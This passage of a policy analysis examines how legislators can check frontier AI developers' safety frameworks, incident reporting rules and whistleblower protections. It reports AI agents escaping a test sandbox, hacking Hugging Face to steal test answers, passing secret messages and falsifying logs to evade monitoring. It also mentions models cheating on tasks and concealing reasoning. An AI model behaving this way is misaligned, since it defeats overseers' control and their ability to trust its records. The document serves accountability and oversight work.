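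Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks' vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept.

The scores predate the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made to their frameworks in 2026. They also cover only written commitments, so a company could raise its score by making a promise and then breaking it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents, that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement.

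The *AI Safety Index* covers more of what companies do. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The 2025 index graded eight companies on the American school scale. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Alibaba Cloud a D-, and the other four a D. In the 2026 index, Anthropic again came first and led in five of the six areas.

Part of the evidence for the 2026 grades comes from a survey of the companies. Of its 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing policies and only three are about models in internal use. A high grade may therefore partly reward a company for answering fully. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, so what it measures is clearer.

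A developer can disclose more while its models become less safe. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A transparency index should reward OpenAI for publishing this, even though it disclosed a loss of safety. A legislator who sees only the rising transparency score could easily think that the models were getting safer.

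### One test for every company

To learn about the models, someone has to test them. An outsider who gives every company's models the same test can also compare them. Suppose an independent firm measured how often AI agents cheat on their assigned tasks and got the following results, which are invented for illustration.

| Developer | Grade for its policies | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
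|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Newest | 4% |
| B | C | Newest | 1% |
| B | C | Cheaper | 40% |

Developer A has the better grade, but developer B's newest model cheated least. B's cheaper model cheated 40 times as often as its newest one. A grade for a company's policies cannot show a difference between two of its models, and a customer or legislator may care about the model that cheats more.

Outsiders can also compare a company's own claims with the results of a shared test. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. But if a developer announced that its next model misbehaved half as often and the independent firm found no improvement, an aide who understood neither test could still ask why the results differed. The difference would not prove the claim false, because the tests might measure different kinds of misbehaviour.

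Such a test would have limits too. Cheating on a task is weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The firm might also have ties to the companies it compared. For example, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which develops tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, on some of the security tests in the Astra card. A firm that ranked OpenAI against its rivals should disclose such work, as auditors in Illinois will have to, even though the work is not evidence of bias.

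### Models that outsiders cannot test

An independent firm could run a shared test on models that companies have released, but not on a model that only a developer's staff use. The published documents also contain the least detail about internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* only covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

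Companies sometimes volunteer information. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the unreleased Astra until it had stronger security controls. The September system card's section on internal use is consistent with this and adds details, such as encryption of the model and monitoring that can alert a person to stop the model's work. But agreement between two statements from the same company is fairly weak evidence, and OpenAI published the fuller account on the day it released the model, after the period of purely internal use had ended.

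The laws largely let companies decide what these disclosures contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which information about internal use to include. The paper proposes a list, and a non-expert could use much of it.

| Subject | Examples of what Charnock and colleagues want disclosed | How a non-expert could use it |
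|---|---|---|
| Abilities | How the internal model is related to public ones; its scores on a few public tests; its share of the company's internal computing | Compare it with the system card if the company later releases the model |
| Use | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews | Watch for changes from one quarter to the next |
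| Safeguards | What monitoring is in place; whether staff have tested if the model can fool it | Ask for the date and a record of the test |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many employees have access | Compare it with access records or employees' accounts |

The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining important systems, even if customers can also use it. This is sensible because the same model may have more freedom and fewer safeguards when the developer's own engineers use it.

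Developers can fairly object that disclosure could show rivals where a company is investing, and that news of a sharp rise in its internal computing might push them to speed up their own work. Details of the safeguards could also help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues would publish only short summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that this cannot fully protect a company whose practices look bad. That is also a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure, since the companies whose practices look worst have the most to gain from withholding information.

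Better documents would still omit problems the company has not found. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed any that it did not know about.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A published decision from the Attorney General on the Astra complaint would answer the narrow question of whether OpenAI had to publish a result for loss of control. If the office found that it did, a non-profit would have caught a violation by reading two documents. If the office accepted OpenAI's hedged wording as a defence, other companies would learn how to word their frameworks so that nobody could hold them to their commitments.

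The cases so far don't show what share of broken promises outsiders catch, because they include only the breaches that somebody noticed. Illinois could provide better evidence from 2028, when auditors start examining the companies' internal records. Suppose that in one year the auditors find 20 breaches, and outsiders separately report six that prove to be real, four of which are also on the auditors' list. Outsiders would then have caught 20 percent of the breaches the auditors found.

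The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many breaches there were in total. The auditors found four of the outsiders' six, or two-thirds. If they found the same share of all breaches, then

total ≈ 20 × 6 / 4 = 30

Together the two groups found 22 breaches, so about eight escaped both. The true number would probably be higher, because a breach that is easy for one group to find is often easy for the other, which inflates the overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

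If outsiders caught 80 percent of the breaches that auditors find, a state could reasonably rely on publication and save the cost of audits. If they caught 5 percent, the complaints against OpenAI, Google and xAI would be a small and unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong. A legislature could calculate this percentage without seeing any company secrets if auditors had to publish a short description of each breach they found. The Illinois act requires auditors to report material deviations but lets the company redact the published copy.

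## Do reporting duties bring serious incidents to light?

An outsider who compares documents can find a problem only if something the company published contains evidence of it. For events inside a company, the state laws rely on developers to report critical safety incidents to an agency. Bommasani and colleagues recommended such a duty. California's Legislature said in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that these reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond" when models develop abilities that may threaten the public.

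Reporting duties had their first big test in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. According to California officials, the best-known of these cases did not have to be reported.

### Four kinds of incident

California wrote the definition of a critical safety incident first. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same four parts:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
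2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after someone or something has been harmed. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a leading model but cause no immediate harm. The developer does not have to report the theft, even though the thieves can now run the model without its safeguards. If they use it a year later to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the theft becomes reportable, but the developer may never learn that the theft led to the death.

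Late changes to SB 53 partly caused this narrowness. One amendment, listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Only the fourth part can still give officials a warning before anyone is hurt, and it has several conditions.

### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running it on models whose safety filters had been weakened for the test. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

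The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, says parts one to three do not apply. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but part three also requires death or injury.

Part four comes closer to applying. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

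The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, which is different from falsifying logs. As the public broadcaster KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exception doesn't cover deceiving OpenAI.

The last condition is the hardest to settle. Catastrophic risk includes the risk of a cyberattack that occurs without meaningful human oversight and causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", which supports the argument that the risk had materially increased. But someone still has to judge how much the compromise of 41 servers raises the risk of a billion-dollar attack. The Institute for Law & AI says the breach may meet one or more of the fourth part's conditions, but considers it far less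 clear that it meets all of them.

### California's answer

At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The spokesperson described the law fairly but did not explain why the fourth part failed to cover this incident.

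Snow answered at the August 10 hearing, at least two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. A legislator could ask whether the office already knew about the faked logs at the time, and if not, whether it looked at the case again.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident. He has a good case. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These events included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the company's controls. But a company could have disputed whether an event had "demonstrably increased" the risk. The veto is also only part of the reason for the gap, because late amendments narrowed SB 53 as well.

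Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI now also wants the law updated. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed it.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

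### How the other cases came out

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July 30 and September 9. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything. If that is right, part four does not apply because there was no deception, but the conclusion comes from the company that would have had to report the incidents.

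The compute threshold may also matter, because developers need not report incidents involving models below it. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below the threshold, but it did not say which ones.

CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

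| Case | How the public learned of it | Parts one to three | Part four |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The victim disclosed the attack; OpenAI then identified its models | No | Arguable |
| Four Claude cases | Anthropic disclosed them | No known death or injury | No, if Anthropic is right that there was no deception |
| A separate Claude case | UK government testers reported it | No known death or injury | Depends on the test records |
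| Meta's model | Meta confirmed it | No known death or injury | Depends on Meta's records |
| Google's Gemini | Google confirmed it | No known death or injury | Depends on Google's records |
| A German website that agents hijacked in May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI | No known death or injury | Depends on OpenAI's records |

The public did not learn of any of these cases from a state agency. Reports to the agencies are confidential, so the table cannot show whether a company also told officials privately.

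Companies sometimes disclose bad news without a legal duty, as Anthropic, Meta and Google did. But they did so after Hugging Face had made the subject hard to ignore, and when other companies already had a reason to search their own records. A company that discovers an incident when the subject is getting less attention may decide not to disclose it.

Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI also controlled the scope of the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation.

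OpenAI and California's Attorney General give different accounts of how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The Attorney General says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Both could be true if OpenAI noticed strange behaviour on its own network but hadn't connected it to Hugging Face. An official could check by comparing the dates of OpenAI's first internal alert that mentioned Hugging Face and the first message between the companies about the attack.

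### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, to the Act's definition of a serious incident. A signatory therefore cannot withhold a report of stolen weights on the grounds that nobody has been hurt. Meta did not sign the Code, so it could argue that only the Act's narrower definition applies to a break-in at Meta.

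European reports must also contain more. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, a company has to describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. It must then update the authorities every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In Illinois, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. With several dated versions, an official can see what the company changed, which makes a consistency check much easier.

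The European duty has gaps of its own. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against treating the Hugging Face case as proof that the system works. It discusses two other incidents. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. The other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the AI Office. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be partly responsible. The dispute over whether the Act covers research and testing adds to that uncertainty.

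In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended expanding incident reporting. The Governor justified the plan by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The public can identify fewer incidents by name, so officials either have information the public lacks or count incidents differently. The Legislature has to write the new definition, and its choice of what triggers a report matters a great deal.

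A legislature could require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or somebody takes a frontier model's weights without permission. The table compares this rule with the existing ones for a company that has signed the European code.

| Event | California and Illinois | EU Act and code | The simpler trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No report | Report | Report |
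| A model breaks into another company during a test | Report only if part four applies | Probably a report, unless the research exemption applies | Report |
| A model falsifies its logs during ordinary work inside the laboratory | Report if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | No report |
| A model gives bad medical advice and one patient dies | Probably no report | Report | No report |
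| A model tries to leave its test environment and fails | Report only if part four applies | No report | No report |

The simpler trigger would have covered every break-in listed earlier, and a lay official could apply it without estimating catastrophic risk. But it would not cover deception that stays inside the laboratory. A legislature could add this trigger as a fifth part, alongside the existing four.

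### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, as safety researchers usually do. They studied how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, report incidents, and identified seven choices that designers of an incident reporting system have to make, including how close to harm an event must come to be reported.

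OpenAI had near misses before the attack. According to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board that the agents later used in the attack, and had seen agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

If a near-miss rule had counted from the June 27 alarm, a report would have been due by June 30 under Illinois's 72-hour deadline and by July 12 under California's 15-day deadline. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in during the week of July 13. An official who received a report in June might have done nothing, but a phone call asking why the test was still running could have made somebody reconsider.

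A weakness in this argument is that the staff who thought the test could continue might also have decided that the alarm was not worth reporting. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, including thresholds for escalating them. A reporting rule that relies on the same people's judgement may fail when the company's own plan does. A factual trigger, such as "an agent reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be closed", leaves less to their judgement.

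Companies would object that such a rule could produce more reports than officials can read. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five large developers each had 80 such events a year, the agency would receive 400 reports, about eight a week, which a small office could read. But the number could grow quickly as companies run more agents, and officials who read a thousand harmless reports may overlook an important one.

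Industry groups complained in 2025 that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. A short form would help. For a near miss, the law could require the date, the model, the system the model had reached and whether the test continued, and let the company explain the incident later.

### Who reports, and to whom

Wei and Heim recommend considering reports from many people, because each may know something the others do not. They cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 percent of the reports and add details to another 7 percent that someone else filed.

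An AI break-in also leaves evidence in several places. Hugging Face had its own logs, and OpenAI's agents entered the account of a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a portal where both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, so a victim could use it.

The form does not suit victims well. California and Illinois both require it to include an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. In mid-July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI had not yet identified the agent as its own. Hugging Face would have struggled to explain whether the model had deceived its developer, because it did not know who the developer was. A separate form for victims could cover only the date, the damage and the technical traces. The agency could then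 ask each large developer whether the traces matched its models.

Pilots can report mistakes to a programme that NASA runs. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Removing names protects pilots well because there are so many of them. An AI company is much harder to disguise, since anyone who followed the news would recognise "a developer whose agents attacked a platform for sharing models". It is more realistic for the agency to know the company's name and keep it from the public, but this does little to reassure a company that fears the agency itself.

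### Learning or punishment

Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes for an incident system. It can help everyone avoid repeating a mistake, or it can hold the company responsible. They find that few systems do both well, because people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. They suggest that a government with both goals may need two separate systems.

OpenAI's case shows how candid reporting can conflict with a developer's legal interests. In August the company published a technical report admitting that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Other developers can learn a lot from that admission, but it is also useful to anyone suing OpenAI, as California's Attorney General did in November. A lawyer might now advise another developer to disclose less in its own reports.

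But a purely voluntary system would depend on the companies with the most to hide choosing to report. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. A legislature could keep penalties for failing to report and for lying in a report, but bar officials from basing a fine on an honest report. The Attorney General could still bring a case using other evidence. Companies would then have a reason to report promptly, although they would still fear that a report would show officials where to look.

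### What a count of zero would mean

No agency appears to have published a count of critical safety incident reports. The first yearly report is due from California in January 2027. In 2025 the Assembly's analysts expected the Office of Emergency Services to need perhaps a few million dollars a year for its work under SB 53, which includes preparing for incident reports.

If the number is zero, officials could present it as good news, and several quite different explanations would fit:

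- No event met the definition.
- An event met it, but the company decided that it did not.
- The company never noticed the event.
- A report arrived, but the office decided that it did not qualify and left it out.

The first explanation may be correct but still not reassuring. Under California's interpretation, the break-in at Hugging Face does not count, so the total for 2026 could be zero despite the most serious AI security incident yet disclosed. A rising total could also be good news if companies were noticing more incidents or had become more willing to report them.

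A legislator can find out which explanation is right by asking the agency for a few more numbers. The agency could state how many reports developers filed, how many the public filed, and how many of each it rejected as outside the definition. It could also list the publicly known cases and mark the ones the developer had reported to it. None of this would reveal a trade secret. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent, and in their guide to the law they call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about them.

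### The car that kept moving

The closest precedent involves Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash whatever the cause, and nobody had to decide first whether it showed an increased risk of catastrophe. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report any collision that causes injury or property damage, and the federal road safety regulator had its own reporting order.

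The next day Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the Highway Patrol and showed them video from the car. According to the department, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information.

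Cruise said at first that it had shown the whole video. It later hired a law firm, which found that employees had meant to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The employees had planned to rely on the video and never described the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the department.

Cruise's first written reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging, and that was harder to explain away. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. With a $112,500 settlement at California's utilities commission, the penalties came to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, because it could not carry passengers in California without them.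 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

An AI incident would have only some of the things that exposed Cruise.

| What exposed Cruise | The nearest thing at Hugging Face | If a model only deceived its developer inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Video that the car recorded automatically | Logs at both companies, though the agents faked parts of their own | The developer's logs |
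| A second agency that knew more | The EU AI Office or another state's Attorney General, if either had better information | Another agency, if the developer had reported to it |
| An injured woman, and the firefighters who freed her | Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself | Nobody outside the company |
| A written report that prosecutors could compare with the video | OpenAI's public statements, but no report that California considered compulsory | A report, if the company accepts that part four applies |

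The Department of Motor Vehicles also knew what to ask for. Officials understand that a video may continue after someone stops it. An official who receives an extract from an AI company's logs may not know what a complete set looks like, or that the company's AI agents could alter the logs. The official's agency could require the company to state in writing what period the logs cover, which systems they come from and whether a model could have changed them. If the answer later proved false, a prosecutor could compare the written statement with the records, as in the Cruise case.

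A second agency can help only if the agencies share their reports. California may send incident reports to the federal government, and New York may share its reports with other government bodies. If two states and the AI Office each received an account of the same break-in, an aide could compare the dates without understanding the attack. The comparison would work best if every form used the same headings.

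### Who heard first?

The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI could provide the best early evidence. If the court sees records of the 80 or more alleged losses of control, lawyers could sort them by the four parts of the definition and by any wider one the Legislature is considering. If only a few involved an outside system, California could require reports of such events without creating much work. If many minor escapes came before serious ones, the case for reporting near misses would be much stronger.

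The next useful number is the share of serious incidents that an agency learned about from the developer before it heard from a victim, a tester or the press. A committee could ask for the date and source of the first notice in each public case, without asking for the report itself. Suppose ten break-ins become public in 2028. If the developers had already told the state about eight, the reporting duty would be doing most of what its supporters promised. If they had told the state about only one, the committee would need to find out whether the definition of an incident excluded the other nine or the companies had ignored the duty to report them.

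This comparison would still leave out incidents with no outside victim. To find those, the state would need access to a company's records or an insider willing to talk.

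## What insiders and sworn testimony can add

In the weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, an OpenAI employee could have told a regulator that the company's agents were escaping from a test. The regulator would not have needed an audit contract or a right of inspection to find out.

Supporters of whistleblower laws see employees as the cheapest source of evidence about a developer. Employees already have the access and expertise that an outside auditor might need several months and $1 million to acquire. Whether they share what they know depends on what they can legally disclose and to whom, and on what they could lose by doing so.

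### Whom the state laws protect

California and Illinois give special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a violation of the AI law | Any employee | Any employee or individual contractor | Covered employees under SB 315; other employees under the general Whistleblower Act |
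| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees, if the risk is catastrophic | Any employee or individual contractor, if the danger is "substantial and specific" | Covered employees under SB 315, if the risk is catastrophic; the general act has a lower bar |
| Whom they may tell outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority; any government agency about a violation | A public body, including a legislator, usually after telling the employer | The emergency agency, the Attorney General or a federal authority |
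| Must large developers run an anonymous internal channel? | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose an engineer in California knows that the biological test in the invented system card used the wrong version of the model. The company's public claim may then be materially false, which would be a violation, so the engineer can report it whatever their job. If the company ran the test exactly as it described but the engineer thinks the questions were far too easy, no one has broken the law. The engineer is then protected only if they are a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

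It is unclear which employees California's SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that the definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Its catastrophic-risk clauses apply only to frontier models, so an employee worried about a model below the compute threshold may have no protection under them.

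Who receives a report also matters. A covered employee in California can't report a catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services if no law has been broken. The employee can report it to the Attorney General, but LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. LawAI also warns that the term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

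The employee can use the company's anonymous channel. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to update the person monthly on the investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except anyone the report accuses. A prosecutor could later compare these dated records of what management knew with the company's public statements. But if only six people worked on a test, the company may be able to guess who reported on it anonymously, and California's law does not expressly bar it from trying to identify that person.

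The penalties for retaliation are weak. California's labour regulator can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. An employee can also sue, and the company then has to prove that it had another reason for its action. The Illinois act doesn't list retaliation as a finable violation or create a right to sue, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

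Illinois also seems to have made a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. An employee who expects confidentiality might have to rely on another exemption.

### How California narrowed its protections

SB 53 started with much broader coverage. Early drafts included board members and corporate officers, and in July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a bill that protected contractors as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between September 2 and 5 limited the special protections to covered employees and narrowed what they could report. The California Report had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties.

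The newspaper compares SB 53 unfavorably with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even before anyone is hurt. SB 53 does protect covered employees who report a catastrophic risk in advance on reasonable belief, and any employee who reports a violation. The newspaper's claim that it protects almost nobody before harm occurs therefore goes too far.

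Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. He defended the result as "a very bold new step in whistleblower protections" because it covers some dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Companies feared that insiders would reveal trade secrets or draw them into public disputes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, also defended the result, saying that wider coverage would lead more people to misuse the protections.

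The companies' concern about trade secrets is fair, but it only partly explains the exclusion of contractors. Reporting information to the Attorney General does not make it public, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. Protecting only confidential reports would have addressed much of the companies' concern while still covering contractors.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

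None of these state laws clearly deals with the pressure OpenAI put on departing employees in 2024 to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. William Saunders, a former safety researcher there, later told senators the consequence of refusing: "You would lose all the equity you had in the company". The agreement also barred employees from revealing that they had signed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused, and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements in May 2024. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

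A rough calculation shows how little the fines help someone in Kokotajlo's position. If an employee with $2 million in equity has a 20 percent chance of losing it by speaking up, the expected loss is $400,000, or 40 times California's maximum fine for retaliation. A reward might help, like the 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers. But even 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be only $300,000, and the employee could not count on the state winning.

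Employees are therefore a cheap source of evidence for the state largely because they bear the cost themselves.

### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill and that Grassley blamed restrictive exit and nondisclosure agreements for silencing staff. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House's draft Great American AI Act has its own version of these protections. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

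The Grassley bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum of 50 casualties. Under the bill, an OpenAI employee who had seen the agents escape in June could have made a protected report without deciding whether the escape was a catastrophic risk or broke a law.

Sayidali and colleagues want three changes to the bills. The first is to penalize companies for writing silencing agreements, which the bills only make unenforceable. The Government Accountability Office found in March that such agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them. In finance, the SEC already treats the agreement itself as a violation, and one of its cases brought an $18 million penalty. The other two changes would protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can revoke, and state expressly that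 taking back equity is retaliation.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis by some of the same writers, warns that the bill might not protect employees who report violations of state AI laws. For example, the federal protections might not cover someone who told a federal official that a company had broken SB 53. Karl Koch, who worked on both pieces, runs an organisation that advises AI insiders, so neither piece is an independent assessment.

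### What a committee can find out for itself

A legislature can also seek testimony. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, existing law in California protects employees who testify before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry" if they reasonably believe that the information discloses a violation. An employee called as a witness in a committee inquiry therefore has much more certain protection than one who takes a private call from a legislator.

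| Tool | What it can establish without technical skill | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a hearing | What the company will say in public, or that its chief executive declined to come | No penalty for staying away |
| Subpoena for documents | Dates, names, old versions and warnings from staff | The company can fight it in court, and the committee has to know what to ask for |
| Testimony under oath | A fixed answer to a factual question, with a criminal penalty for a deliberate lie | "I don't recall", and statements of belief |
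| Written questions | Details that the committee can compare with a system card | Delay, and answers to a slightly different question |
| Rival experts who answer the same question | Where specialists disagree, and what evidence would change their minds | Experts with similar interests may agree and be wrong |

The Senate used the weakest of these, an invitation, for a hearing on "rogue" AI agents on September 30, 2026. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Outside experts described the attack on Hugging Face instead, and much of the discussion concerned liability and competition with China. They could explain how the agents broke in, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm on June 27. To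 learn that, the Senate would have to subpoena the messages or question the person who made the decision under oath.

Hawley had already sent OpenAI 16 written questions and called it reckless that testing continued after the company detected the behaviour. The answers were due on October 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The hearing took place a day before that deadline. If senators hold a hearing after the answers arrive, they can ask about any gaps.

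An earlier exchange shows how written questions can help a legislature check a company's promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that, according to people familiar with the matter, the team never got close to that share. When five senators asked about the promise that summer, the company replied that the promise had always applied to safety work across the whole company. An aide who didn't know how much computing power safety research needs could still see that the reply and the original announcement described the promise differently.

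Sworn testimony works best for establishing plain facts, and even then the wording of the question matters. Altman told a Senate subcommittee under oath in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In December 2024 he said he had once had a small indirect stake through an investment fund. The statements may be compatible, since "equity" can mean shares a person currently holds directly. A senator who had asked whether he had ever held a stake, directly or through a fund, would probably have got the fuller answer in 2023.

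An oath adds much less credibility to opinions than to factual claims. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and prosecutors never charged any of them with perjury. An executive who swears "I believe the model is safe" runs a similarly small risk of being charged.

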